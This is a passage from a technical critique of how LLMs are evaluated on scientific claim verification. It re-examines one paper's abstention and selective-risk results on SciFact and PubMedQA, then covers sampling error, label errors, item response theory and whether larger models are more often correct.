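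Some of these differences, such as the 0.6-point rise in GPT-5.2's risk, are small enough to be due to chance. The rise in all six is also weaker evidence than six independent results would be, because they share an auditor and a set of questions. Still, these figures provide no evidence that withholding the least confident fifth of the answers reduces error on PubMedQA.

A likely cause is that "maybe" answers always have fairly low confidence, so abstention discards them early even when they are right.

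Risk may still fall at lower coverages. Each AURC is below the system's risk at full coverage, which would normally show that risk does fall, but the line to zero makes that inference unsafe. Even if it does, improvements that appear only at low coverage would not help a doctor who wanted most of their questions answered.

### Which gold labels did the SciFact test use?

On SciFact, abstention appears to work extremely well, with risk falling from about 0.60 at full coverage to about 0.50 at 0.8 coverage. No confidence score can lower the risk of a system with accuracy *a* below 1 − *a*/*c* at coverage *c*, and the published risks are almost exactly at that limit. The table compares the published risks with the limits, and the macro-F1 scores with the formula for tests with a single label.

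| Accuracy | Macro-F1: formula | Macro-F1: published | Risk at 0.8: lowest possible | Risk at 0.8: published | Risk at 0.9: lowest possible | Risk at 0.9: published | AURC: lowest possible | AURC: published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.405 | 0.192 | 0.192 | 0.494 | 0.506 | 0.550 | 0.549 | 0.229 | 0.221 |
| 0.400 | 0.190 | 0.190–0.191 | 0.500 | 0.506 | 0.556 | 0.556–0.561 | 0.233 | 0.224–0.225 |
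| 0.395 | 0.189 | 0.189 | 0.506 | 0.496–0.506 | 0.561 | 0.551–0.561 | 0.238 | 0.223–0.228 |

The risks are all within about 0.013 of the limit. Some of them are below it, as are all six areas. Drawing straight lines between widely spaced points would explain the values below the limit, because the curve 1 − *a*/*c* bends downwards and a line between two points on it lies below the curve. With an accuracy of 0.395, for example, a line between coverages of 0.7 and 0.9 gives a risk of 0.498 at 0.8, although the true minimum is 0.506.

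So for each of the six systems, nearly every right answer must have had higher confidence than nearly every wrong one. That would be remarkable for a general-purpose auditor on specialist text, especially since the same auditor achieved no such separation on PubMedQA.

The macro-F1 scores are also odd because they all fit the single-label formula. This means that either every gold label in the test was the same or each system gave every claim the same answer.

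The results without the auditor rule out the second explanation, if they come from the same claims. Without the auditor, the system always gives its non-committal answer, NEI, and is right every time, so every gold label must be NEI. Its macro-F1 is 0.333, the value the formula gives for a perfect score.

The results without abstention are also consistent with every gold label being NEI. The system had to give a definite answer to each claim, and its accuracy was zero, as it would be if every correct answer was NEI. Of 200 claims with SciFact's usual mix of labels, about 125 would be supported or refuted, and a system choosing between "supports" and "refutes" would have to pick the wrong one on all 125 to score zero.

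The tables in the paper's first version, dated 15 February 2026, therefore suggest that every gold label in the SciFact test was NEI. Abdaljalil and colleagues have released their code, and counting the gold labels it loads would confirm or refute this inference.

The researchers instead say that the perfect scores are degenerate and don't show perfect reasoning. In their account, the system without an auditor falls back on a default that "mirrors the majority or null label", and abstention suppresses the errors. But according to Wadden and colleagues, SciFact's most common label covers only 41% of the training and development claims and a third of the test claims, so a default that matched it would reach an accuracy of at most about 0.41. Abstention can't make up the difference, because accuracy counts every item. The same default also scored only 0.175 on PubMedQA, where nothing suppressed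 its errors.

They take the zero accuracy as confirmation that abstention is the main way the system controls error. But abstention, as they define it, withholds answers without changing them. The main accuracy figures already include every answer, so switching abstention off should have left GPT-5.2 at 0.395. The answers themselves must have changed for accuracy to fall to zero, most likely because the system could no longer answer NEI.

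### How the labels could all be NEI

There are at least three ways this could have happened.

- The researchers may have tested only claims whose gold label really is NEI. SciFact's training set has 304 of these, enough for a sample of 200.
- The code may have misread the labels. The system's own answer is "SUPPORTS", but the Hugging Face copy of the dataset spells the gold label "SUPPORT". A program that treated any label it didn't recognise as NEI could turn a normal set of labels into 200 NEIs.
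- The code may have used SciFact's test claims, whose labels aren't public, and filled in the blanks with NEI. But the researchers say they used the dataset's gold evidence sentences, which are normally withheld along with the labels.

Under all three explanations, "accuracy" is just the share of claims on which a system answered NEI, about 40%. If the claims really were NEI, that figure correctly measures recall on NEI, and it is poor, since the systems gave an unjustified verdict on the other 60%. If the code got the labels wrong, many of the supposed errors could have been correct verdicts, so the systems' real accuracies could be much higher than 40% and might differ more than the table suggests.

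The near-perfect curves don't fit easily with all-NEI labels. If every label were NEI, only NEI answers would be right, so the curves would mean that these answers had higher confidence than almost all the decided verdicts. The published confidence formula usually assigns NEI answers lower confidence, since finding no evidence gives a gap near zero. If the NEI answers had ranked last, risk at a coverage of 0.8 would have been about 0.75, not 0.50.

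A possible explanation is that the system gives full confidence to claims that arrive with no evidence. A SciFact claim labelled NEI has no gold evidence sentences, so the auditor has nothing to compare with the conditions, and the formula doesn't define a confidence score. If the code used 1 as a default, all such claims would share the top score, ahead of every verdict based on a real comparison. The coverage axis starts at 0.4 in the SciFact plot but at 0 in the PubMedQA plot, as we'd expect if about 40% of the SciFact answers were tied at the top and no threshold could remove them.

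This explanation fits SciFact fairly well, since 37–38% of its training and development claims have no evidence. It would also explain why all six systems have almost the same score, since the language model can't affect the result when no comparison is made. But it requires a decided verdict from the auditor on nearly all the other claims, which seems unlikely with thresholds that the researchers describe as conservative. The cause is therefore much less certain than the conclusion that the gold labels were all the same.

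Whatever the cause, these SciFact results can't show that accuracy fails to separate models on scientific verification, because a test with one gold label doesn't measure whether a system can tell supported, refuted and unsettled claims apart. Of the two datasets, only PubMedQA gives usable evidence on the first premise, and the models' accuracies on it differ widely.

### Two claims about reliability

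Abdaljalil and colleagues seem to contradict themselves. They say that models with similar accuracy can "differ substantially" in reliability, but also that the differences "narrow substantially" at equal coverage.

Both could be true if the systems differ in caution but not in skill. At the same confidence threshold, one system might answer 60% of the claims and another 90%, and the more selective one would make fewer errors. If the thresholds were adjusted so that both answered 80%, the difference would disappear. A user could then make the systems equally reliable by changing a threshold, and would have little reason to prefer one to the other. Testing this requires each system's coverage at a common threshold, which the paper's tables don't include.

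The published risks don't show the narrowing either. The table gives the gap between the highest and lowest risk among the six systems.

| Dataset | Gap at full coverage | Gap at 0.9 | Gap at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 0.210 | 0.224 | 0.200 |
| SciFact | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.010 |

The systems differ a lot on PubMedQA and hardly at all on SciFact. On each dataset, the gap between them is about the same at all three coverages, whether or not they withhold any answers.

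The researchers also conclude that abstention affects reliability more than the choice of model. As evidence, they say a smaller model at reduced coverage sometimes has lower risk than a larger model that answers everything. On PubMedQA, Flan-T5 has a risk of 0.463 at a coverage of 0.8, compared with 0.650 for GPT-5.2 at full coverage. But Flan-T5's risk is 0.440 when it answers every question, so its advantage comes from the choice of model. The conclusion holds only on SciFact, where withholding a fifth of the answers lowers risk by 9 to 11 points and changing the model alters it by at most one point.

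## Label errors and small test sets as another cause of poor separation

Models can have similar scores even if accuracy is the right metric. The test may have too few items to reveal a real difference, or so many wrong labels that a better model scores only slightly higher. The remedy would then be a larger test with better labels rather than a different metric.

Label errors tend to narrow the gap between models' scores, because a model loses a mark when it answers a mislabeled item correctly. A small test set makes each score higher or lower by chance, which can hide a real gap or create a false one but doesn't consistently narrow it.

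### Sampling error with 200 items

Abdaljalil and colleagues apparently used 200 items from each dataset. At an accuracy of 0.4, the standard error is then √(0.4 × 0.6 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points. If two models near that accuracy make their errors independently, their accuracies must differ by more than about 10 points for the gap to be significant at the 5% level.

By this standard, six of the 15 pairs of systems on PubMedQA differ significantly, but no system differs significantly from the next one in the ranking. With a test set of this size, if two models truly differed by 10 points, the measured gap would fall below the limit about half the time. The true gap would have to be about 14 points for an 80% chance of detecting it.

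Testing 15 pairs also gives 15 chances of a false alarm. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes repeated-measures analysis of variance, a single test of whether any of several models differ.

On SciFact, the scores are closer together than they would normally be by chance. If six equally good models made independent errors on 200 claims, the best would score about 9 points above the worst on average. The published scores differ by 1 point, which the small test set can't explain. The systems were probably right on nearly all the same claims, as we'd expect if the shared auditor determined most of the verdicts.

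### Comparing models item by item

A paired comparison is more precise when two models answer the same items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each item and calculating the standard error of those differences. Items that both models get right, or both get wrong, then cancel out. Suppose only the first model is right on *b* of the *n* items, and only the second is right on *c*. Then:

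- gap = (*b* − *c*) / *n*
- standard error of the gap = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

The table applies this to two models that get 84 and 76 of 200 items right, a gap of 4 points.

| Only the first is right | Only the second is right | Standard error | Gap / standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1.7 points | 2.3 |
| 24 | 16 | 3.1 points | 1.3 |
| 52 | 44 | 4.9 points | 0.8 |

The last row shows what independent errors would produce. In the first row, the models disagree on only 12 items, and the same 4-point gap is significant.

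Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, made paired comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on most tests, the standard error of the difference was about the same as the standard error of one model's score. With 200 items and accuracy near 0.4, that would be 3.5 points, so the threshold for a significant difference would be about 7 points. Nine of the 15 pairs on PubMedQA would exceed it. The threshold could be even lower for these systems because they share an auditor, but calculating it requires each system's result on every item.

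Part of the remaining error arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time, and averaging several answers to each question reduces it. Wang gives the example of models that solve about half of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Two such models must differ by 11 points for the test to separate them in an unpaired comparison, 8 in a paired one, and only 2 to 4 if the researcher also averages repeated answers.

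Abdaljalil and colleagues instead set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At zero temperature, the model always gives its more likely answer, so its chance of being right on each question becomes either 0 or 1. The variance of that chance across questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4, and averaging repeated answers to each question can't reduce it.

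Miller also calculates the smallest gap between two models that a test of 198 questions can detect 80% of the time, which is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. These figures are slightly too high because Miller uses 1/9 for the variance of the difference between the two models' scores. The assumed correlation of 0.5 between the scores gives a variance of 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 0.5 × 1/12 = 1/12. The corrected gaps are 12.9 and 6.8 points. The same correction lowers Miller's estimate of the number of questions needed to detect a 3-point gap from 969 to 727.

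All these formulas assume the items are independent. Some reading tests ask many questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Miller found that accounting for this dependence tripled the standard error on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Treating the 450 rows in the Hugging Face copy of SciFact as separate items would cause a milder version of the problem, since several rows can repeat one claim.

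Tests that use a language model as the grader have another source of error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ignoring the choice of grader and the wording of its instructions made standard errors 53–70% too small. SciFact and PubMedQA don't need a grader, because a program can compare the answer with the gold label. But Abdaljalil and colleagues tried only one auditor, and that choice could affect their results in much the same way.

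### The sampling error of selective risk

Selective risk is usually harder to estimate than accuracy, because it leaves out the withheld answers and so uses fewer items. Abdaljalil and colleagues limit its sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality. If a system gives *n* answers at a threshold fixed in advance, the probability that the measured risk differs from the true risk by more than *ε* is at most

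2 exp(−2*nε*²).

Setting this to 0.05 gives *ε* = √(ln 40 / (2*n*)). For 160 answers (80% of 200), *ε* is 0.107, or about 11 percentage points either way. The table compares this bound with the usual margin of 1.96 standard errors.

| Coverage | Answers given | Hoeffding's bound | Usual margin, if risk is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 200 | 9.6 points | 6.9 points |
| 0.8 | 160 | 10.7 points | 7.7 points |
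| 0.4 | 80 | 15.2 points | 11.0 points |
| 0.2 | 40 | 21.5 points | 15.5 points |

Hoeffding's bound is wider than the usual margin because it holds whatever the true risk is, while the usual margin shrinks when errors are rare. With 80 answers and a risk of 5%, the standard error is 2.4 points, compared with 3.5 points for accuracy on all 200 items. Abstention can therefore make the estimate more precise, but only if it removes most of the errors.

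Abdaljalil and colleagues warn that estimates become unstable at very low coverage, but they don't apply the bound to their own results. For example, Flan-T5's one-point advantage on SciFact at a coverage of 0.8 amounts to fewer than two claims out of 160.

Pairing is also less helpful here, because two models usually withhold different items. If each withheld a random fifth of the 200 items, they would have only 128 answered items in common on average. The bound also covers only a single threshold, so a researcher who tried 20 thresholds and reported the best result would need a margin of about 14 points at 160 answers. If 200 items are too few to separate two models by accuracy, 200 will usually be too few to separate the models by selective risk.

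### Wrong and ambiguous labels

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) studied how faulty labels affect model rankings. They collected 1,749 items from 14 datasets, including SciFact. For each item, the model decides whether a document supports a statement. The label "not attributable" covers both statements the document contradicts and statements it doesn't settle.

To find suspicious labels, the researchers ran four large models on every item and kept the 40% on which at least one model disagreed with the gold label. They then used GPT-4o mini to check whether the models' reasoning was complete, coherent and justified. Two of the researchers examined each of the remaining 344 items.

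They concluded that 117 labels (6.7% of all items) were wrong and 159 items (9.1%) were ambiguous. The model was clearly mistaken on only 68 items. So when a strong model disagreed with the label and gave convincing reasons, the label was wrong more often than the model was.

| Kind of ambiguity | Share of ambiguous items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | The statement gives a person's full name, but the document doesn't |
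| Linguistic | 29.6% | A key phrase has more than one meaning |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | The reader has to know that H₂O is water |
| Numerical | 10.1% | The document gives 1000.3 and the statement 1000 |
| Other | 2.5% | |

The researchers then corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous items. The next table gives each model's macro-F1, out of 100, before and after. "R1" marks models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

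| Model | Original items | Rank | Cleaned items | Rank | Ambiguous items, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 | 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.9 | 6 | 81.2 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.7 | 7 | 79.5 | 7 | 10.6 |
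| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.9 | 8 | 78.1 | 8 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 | 9 | 67.2 | 9 | 13.5 |

After the cleaning, MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, fell from second place to fifth. By Wang's rule, a gap of about 2 points is significant on a test of this size, so MiniCheck was level with o1 before the cleaning and clearly behind it afterwards. It also lost a clear lead over R1-Llama.

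The way Seo and colleagues found the errors may have contributed to this. They examined only items on which one of the four large models disagreed with the label, so every correction moved a label towards one of those models' answers. They left the four models out of the ranking to avoid bias, but o1 comes from the same company as two of them and may judge items similarly.

The same selection could explain why most models did far worse than guessing on the ambiguous items. An item could enter this set only if a strong model's answer had differed from its label, so similar models would often be marked wrong on it too. Seo and colleagues suggest another cause, which is that datasets differ in how they label ambiguous cases.

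Only one of SciFact's 90 items in this study was ambiguous, and the cleaning raised most models' scores by about a point. But the researchers had already discarded statements that a language model considered unverifiable, and they couldn't detect confusion between "refuted" and NEI because the two share a label. They warn against applying their overall figure of 16% wrong or ambiguous items to the original datasets, because of this filtering and because they didn't examine every item.

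### How wrong labels compress scores

Suppose a share *e* of the labels on a three-label test are wrong. Even a perfect model can then score only 1 − *e*. If the label errors are random, a model that is wrong about one of these items matches the wrong label half the time. A model with a true accuracy of *q* therefore scores

*q*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *q*)*e*/2.

The table gives the scores of two models whose true accuracies are 95% and 85%.

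| Wrong labels | Better model | Worse model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 85.0% | 10.0 points |
| 10% | 85.8% | 77.3% | 8.5 points |
| 20% | 76.5% | 69.5% | 7.0 points |
| 60% | 39.5% | 38.5% | 1.0 point |

With 10% of the labels wrong, the test needs about 40% more items to detect the same true difference. But the gap is still 8.5 points, so ordinary labelling errors can't make very different models score nearly the same. In Seo and colleagues' results, cleaning the labels widened the range of the nine models' scores only from 17.0 to 18.8 points.

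The last row resembles the published SciFact scores. Competent annotators wouldn't get 60% of the labels wrong, but a faulty program could. If Abdaljalil and colleagues' code turned every label into NEI, about 62% of SciFact's labels would be wrong. The formula wouldn't apply exactly, because those errors wouldn't be random. A perfect system would still score about 38%.

A ceiling matters more when models are close to it. Seo and colleagues tested twelve general-purpose models on 89 cleaned SciFact items, and ten of them scored between 92 and 96 without worked examples. With so few items, the standard error is nearly 3 points, so most of the ten can't be told apart.

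Llama 3.3 70B scored 93.3 on one test and 40% in the system of Abdaljalil and colleagues. The two tests aren't fully comparable, because one has two labels and the other has three, but occasional mistakes by SciFact's annotators can't account for a difference of more than 50 points.

Random label errors shrink the gap between two models' scores without changing which model is expected to score higher. Systematic errors can change which model scores higher, because a model that makes the same mistakes as the annotators is marked correct for them.

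Annotators can also disagree without any of them being wrong. If three of five annotators label a claim "supported" and two label it NEI, a single gold label gives a model full credit for the first answer and none for the second. *STABLEVAL* (2026) criticises this kind of scoring for ignoring disagreement that can affect how systems compare, and looks for rankings that stay stable when the annotators vary.

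Researchers have studied the same problem in natural language inference, where the task, like the auditor's, is to judge whether one text follows from another. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues for detecting ambiguous items, and *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) uses explanations to analyse why labels vary.

### Which tests separate models

A larger test doesn't always separate models better. Developers often train small models on different collections of text to predict which collection would produce the best large model. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Signal and Noise*. A test is useful for this prediction if it ranks the small models in the same order as large models trained on the same collections.

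The researchers define a test's signal as the difference between the highest and lowest scores, divided by the average score. Its noise is how much one model's score varies over the last few saved copies from its training, relative to the average. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted well how often the two orders agreed, but their ratio did, accounting for 63% of the variation in agreement between tests.

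By this definition, the signal of Abdaljalil and colleagues' six systems is 0.025 on SciFact and 0.48 on PubMedQA. We can't calculate the matching noise because that would require copies of each model from different points in training.

Heineman and colleagues also studied MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. The 16 subjects with the highest ratios predicted the order of the larger models better than the whole test did. Of the 20 subjects with wrong labels on at least 5% of their questions, ten were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. About seven would be there by chance, so this is only weak evidence that wrong labels lower the ratio.

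They made much larger gains by scoring how much probability the model gave to the correct answer, instead of marking each answer right or wrong. On a set of mathematics problems, this raised the ratio from 1.9 to 88.6. The results of small models then correctly predicted which of two larger models would do better 90% of the time, up from 51%. The small models could solve few of the problems, so right-or-wrong marking captured little of what they had learned. Accuracy can therefore be a poor measure for a reason unrelated to abstention.

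Item response theory, a method from educational testing, looks for the individual questions that fail to separate models. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) gives the standard formula:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty))).

Suppose one model's ability is half a unit above a question's difficulty and another's is half a unit below. If the question's discrimination is 2, their chances of answering correctly are 73% and 27%. If the discrimination is 0.2, the chances are 52% and 48%, so the question gives almost no evidence about which model is better.

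A question with a wrong label can have negative discrimination, because better models are more likely to be marked wrong on it. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) treats negative or near-zero values as a sign that a question may be faulty. It found MMLU questions on which some models did worse despite doing well on the rest of the test.

However, low discrimination doesn't prove that a label is wrong. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) found that the MMLU subjects with the lowest average discrimination were three mathematics subjects, which were also relatively difficult for the models it analysed. The method also needs results from many models. With only six systems, estimates for individual SciFact claims would be mostly noise.

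### Telling the explanations apart

Both explanations can be true of the same test. They make different predictions about what would happen if researchers improved it.

| Change | If noise hides differences in accuracy | If accuracy hides differences in reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Add many more items | Accuracies separate | Accuracies stay close, but selective risks separate |
| Correct the labels | Accuracies spread out and ranks may change | Accuracies stay close |
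| Repeat the test on new items | The order by selective risk changes at random | The same models have the lower selective risk again |
| Sort errors by type | Equally accurate models make similar errors | One gives more false verdicts |

The rank changes that Seo and colleagues found support noise as the explanation when models have similar scores. Wen and colleagues' results instead suggest that accuracy can hide differences in reliability, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were equally accurate but gave false verdicts at different rates. Better labels might change the gap between those rates, but the gap is unlikely to be a chance result of a small test set.

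The results of Abdaljalil and colleagues support neither explanation. On SciFact, the systems are too similar in accuracy and selective risk for either metric to separate them, and on PubMedQA, accuracy already separates the best system from the worst.

A proper test would need far more than 200 items. Suppose two models are equally accurate, but their selective risks at a coverage of 0.8 are 5 points apart and both near 0.5. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a researcher would need about 1,960 items if the models' errors were independent. Pairing the models' results by item could reduce this to about 980 if Wang's rule held and both models answered the same items. SciFact has 1,109 claims with public labels and PubMedQA has 1,000 labelled questions, so either dataset would be barely large enough even in the best case.

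## Model size as a sign of correctness

Abdaljalil and colleagues' last premise is that larger models are not reliably more correct. In their experiment, Flan-T5-large, by far the smallest of the six models, had the best accuracy on PubMedQA, and GPT-5.2 had the worst. But a separate program, the same one for all six models, chose the verdicts, so this is weak evidence about how well large and small models judge evidence themselves.

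A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. Qwen 3.5 9B, for example, has about nine billion. The idea that larger models are more correct combines three claims with different levels of support. There is strong evidence that larger models know more, mixed evidence that they are right more often when they answer, and little evidence that size alone makes them better at judging when to answer.

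Suppose a small model answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 45 right, while a large model answers all 100 and gets 65 right. The large model gives more correct answers, but only 65% of its answers are right, compared with 75% for the small one. These figures don't show which model's confidence better predicts whether its answers are right. If the large model withheld its 40 least confident answers, 55 of the other 60 might be right.

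### What improves with size

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models on 6,000 difficult factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering, which the models had to answer from memory. Their employer, the testing company Artificial Analysis, reported in an announcement also titled *AA-Omniscience* (2025) that among models whose size is public, larger ones tended to get more questions right.

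Larger models have also done better at verification. On the test that Seo and colleagues cleaned of wrong labels, Llama 3.3 70B scored about 11 points higher than Llama 3.1 8B. But MiniCheck, with only seven billion parameters, beat both, probably because its developers trained it for this task. Size is therefore most informative for comparing models trained in similar ways.

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that a model's different abilities often improve together. Someone without test results for a task therefore has some reason to expect the larger of two similar models to do it better.

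They also cite evidence that larger models are better at estimating whether their answers are right. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that a suitably prompted language model could estimate the probability that its answer was correct, and that larger models gave better-calibrated probabilities. A model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it considers 70% likely to be right are right. Kadavath and colleagues mostly studied base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't had the further training that turns them into assistants, so the result may not hold for the models that people normally use.

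Good calibration is also not enough to decide which answers to withhold. A model that is right 60% of the time and assigns 60% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

### A smaller model that got more claims right

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba et al., 2026) compared models of different sizes on 300 claims from AVeriTeC, which covers general topics rather than science. For each claim, every model received the same passages, usually eight. Some were notes that AVeriTeC's annotators had written about the claim, and the rest were notes about other claims on similar subjects. The models could not search for more evidence.

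| Model | Right, of 300 | Supported, of 105 | Refuted, of 105 | NEI, of 45 | Conflicting, of 45 | Decided verdicts | Right, as a share of decided verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 186 | 72 | 74 | 33 | 7 | 203 | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 156 | 44 | 73 | 38 | 1 | 146 | 81% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 157 | 44 | 76 | 36 | 1 | 159 | 76% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 99 | 19 | 38 | 42 | 0 | 79 | 72% |

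The 9B model was right on 30 more claims than the 27B model, a gap of 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 5 to 15). The three larger models are similar in size, but one was right far less often than the other two. Taking the majority verdict from five runs of the 9B model, each with the passages in a different order, raised its score to 196.

The 27B model scored lower because it answered NEI on 151 claims, compared with 93 for the 9B model. The 27B model's NEI was unnecessary on 113 claims, and the 9B model's on 60. But the 27B model gave 28 false verdicts, compared with 50 for the 9B model. The larger model would therefore be better for someone who considers a false verdict much more than twice as harmful as an unnecessary NEI.

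The last column gives some support to the idea that larger models are right more often when they give a verdict. However, the gap between 75% and 81% is only about 1.2 times its standard error if the two models' errors are independent. The 27B model also gave verdicts on 57 fewer claims. The 9B model might have reached 81% too if it had withheld its 57 least certain verdicts.

One claim was that two named men had received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The relevant passage described an unnamed pair who threw rashers of bacon at a man and each received eight months at Blackfriars Crown Court. The 9B model predicted "supported", which matches the gold label, and its explanation described the missing names as "a minor gap". The 27B model predicted NEI because no passage linked the named men to the event, and Gemma also predicted NEI.

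Many careful readers would agree with the 27B model. The prompt's rule was to answer "supported" only if the passages established the whole claim, but "refuted" if a passage contradicted any part of it. A model that applies this rule strictly will find fewer claims supported but about as many refuted. The 27B model fits this pattern, with 28 fewer supported claims right than the 9B model but only one fewer refuted claim. It may have scored lower because it followed the prompt more literally than the annotators applied their own standard, not because it read the evidence less well.

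The experiment may have favoured the smaller model in other ways. Pavlíček and colleagues developed the prompt in earlier work that used only the 9B model, and they didn't try a version adapted to the larger one. They compressed every model's parameters to four bits each to save memory, and switched off reasoning, the working that many recent models write out before they answer. The result shows that a user can't assume a larger model will be right more often with a given prompt. Because of these choices, and because all the models tested are far smaller than the leading ones, it doesn't show that larger models are generally worse at verification.

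### Strictness and judgement

Pavlíček and colleagues also removed the annotators' notes on each claim, leaving only notes about other claims. The 9B model still gave a decided verdict on 43 of the 300 claims, and the 27B model on 21. Some of these verdicts may have been reasonable, because a note about one claim can be relevant to another. The 9B model's verdict matched the gold label in 27 cases and the 27B model's in 17, although the models may sometimes have relied on memory.

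The larger model seems to be the better judge, but it also gave fewer verdicts when the evidence was available, so it may just require stronger evidence before it decides. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people notice faint sounds or lights, can separate better judgment from a stricter threshold for deciding.

The theory assumes that the evidence for each claim seems stronger or weaker to the model, and that the model gives a decided verdict if this apparent strength passes a threshold. It also assumes that apparent strength follows a normal distribution with the same spread whether or not the real evidence is present. The distance between the averages of the two distributions, in standard deviations, is then

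d′ = z(share decided with the evidence) − z(share decided without it),

where z converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A model that only raises its threshold gives fewer verdicts in both conditions, and its d′ stays the same. A model that can't tell the conditions apart has a d′ of 0.

| Model | Decided with the evidence | Decided without it | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 67.7% | 14.3% | 1.52 |
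| Qwen 3.5 27B | 48.7% | 7.0% | 1.44 |

The difference in d′ is about half its standard error, so the 27B model seems to have been stricter than the 9B model but no better at detecting whether the evidence was there. The values of d′ are approximate, partly because 45 of the claims have the gold label NEI even with the annotators' notes in place. Pavlíček and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without this calculation. They also warn against treating strictness as a property of larger models, since Joren and colleagues found the opposite association with size in question answering.

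The same pattern appeared when several models worked on each claim together. In a procedure that Pavlíček and colleagues call a Tribunal, two models quote passages that support or refute the claim. Another model, the auditor, judges what each quotation shows without knowing whether it was chosen to support or refute the claim. A program works out the verdict from the quotations that pass. If none pass, the Tribunal gives no verdict, which the researchers score as NEI.

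| Models that quote | Auditor | Right, of 300 | Decided verdicts | Right, as a share of decided verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | 9B | 164 | 166 | 78% |
| 9B | 27B | 153 | 149 | 79% |
| 27B | 9B | 161 | 156 | 81% |
| 27B | 27B | 156 | 153 | 79% |

A larger auditor produced fewer verdicts, but they were not noticeably more accurate. When the 9B model supplied the quotations, the 9B auditor accepted 106 findings in support of claims and the 27B auditor accepted 68.

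The larger auditor rejected more irrelevant passages. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. With the real evidence removed, the 9B auditor accepted a note about a prank website called React 365 as refuting this claim, while the 27B auditor rejected the note. Overall, with the evidence removed, the Tribunal gave 38 verdicts when the 9B model did everything and 25 when the 27B model was the auditor. But d′ was about the same for both, at 1.28 and 1.37.

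The choice of auditor affected the outcome much more than the choice of models that supplied the quotations. Two Tribunals with the same auditor reached the same outcome on 85–95% of the claims, while two with the same quoting models but auditors of different sizes did so on 72–75%. This supports the earlier explanation of why Abdaljalil and colleagues' six systems scored so similarly on SciFact, since all six shared an auditor.

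### Questions that a model should decline

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on AbstentionBench, which covers a much wider range of cases. It combines 20 datasets and contains more than 35,000 questions that a model should decline to answer. One example asks how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Other questions contain false assumptions or ask about events that happened after the model's training. The researchers created some of the mathematics and science questions by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary problems.

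A response counts as declining if the model avoids a direct answer, for example by expressing doubt or pointing out missing information. Another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified the responses, and its labels matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

The researchers compared Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. On average, the larger models declined almost the same share of the unanswerable questions as the smallest. This share doesn't measure judgement alone, because a stricter model could decline more of these questions without judging them any better. But the models were seldom so strict that they declined questions they should have answered.

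More accurate models weren't always better at declining to answer, either. On a set of school mathematics problems, models that solved more of the complete problems also declined more of the incomplete ones. On FreshQA, where some answers had changed since the models' training, the more accurate models declined less often.

Further training had a larger effect than size. The researchers tested DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, which developers made by training Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B, respectively, to reason at length. Each has the same number of parameters as the model it came from, so size can't explain the differences between them. The reasoning models were generally more accurate on solvable problems, but they declined unanswerable questions 24% less often on average. Their reasoning often included doubts, but they still gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing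 details.

When s1.1 was allowed to reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but it declined to answer as often as before or less often. The researchers suspect that the kind of training s1.1 received rewards definite answers too heavily. Changing how much OpenAI's o1 reasoned gave mixed results, so longer reasoning doesn't always have this effect.

An instruction describing when to decline made both ordinary and reasoning models decline more often, so some of the failures must have come from how readily the models answered by default. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that such an instruction solves the underlying problem, which they believe is poor reasoning about uncertainty.

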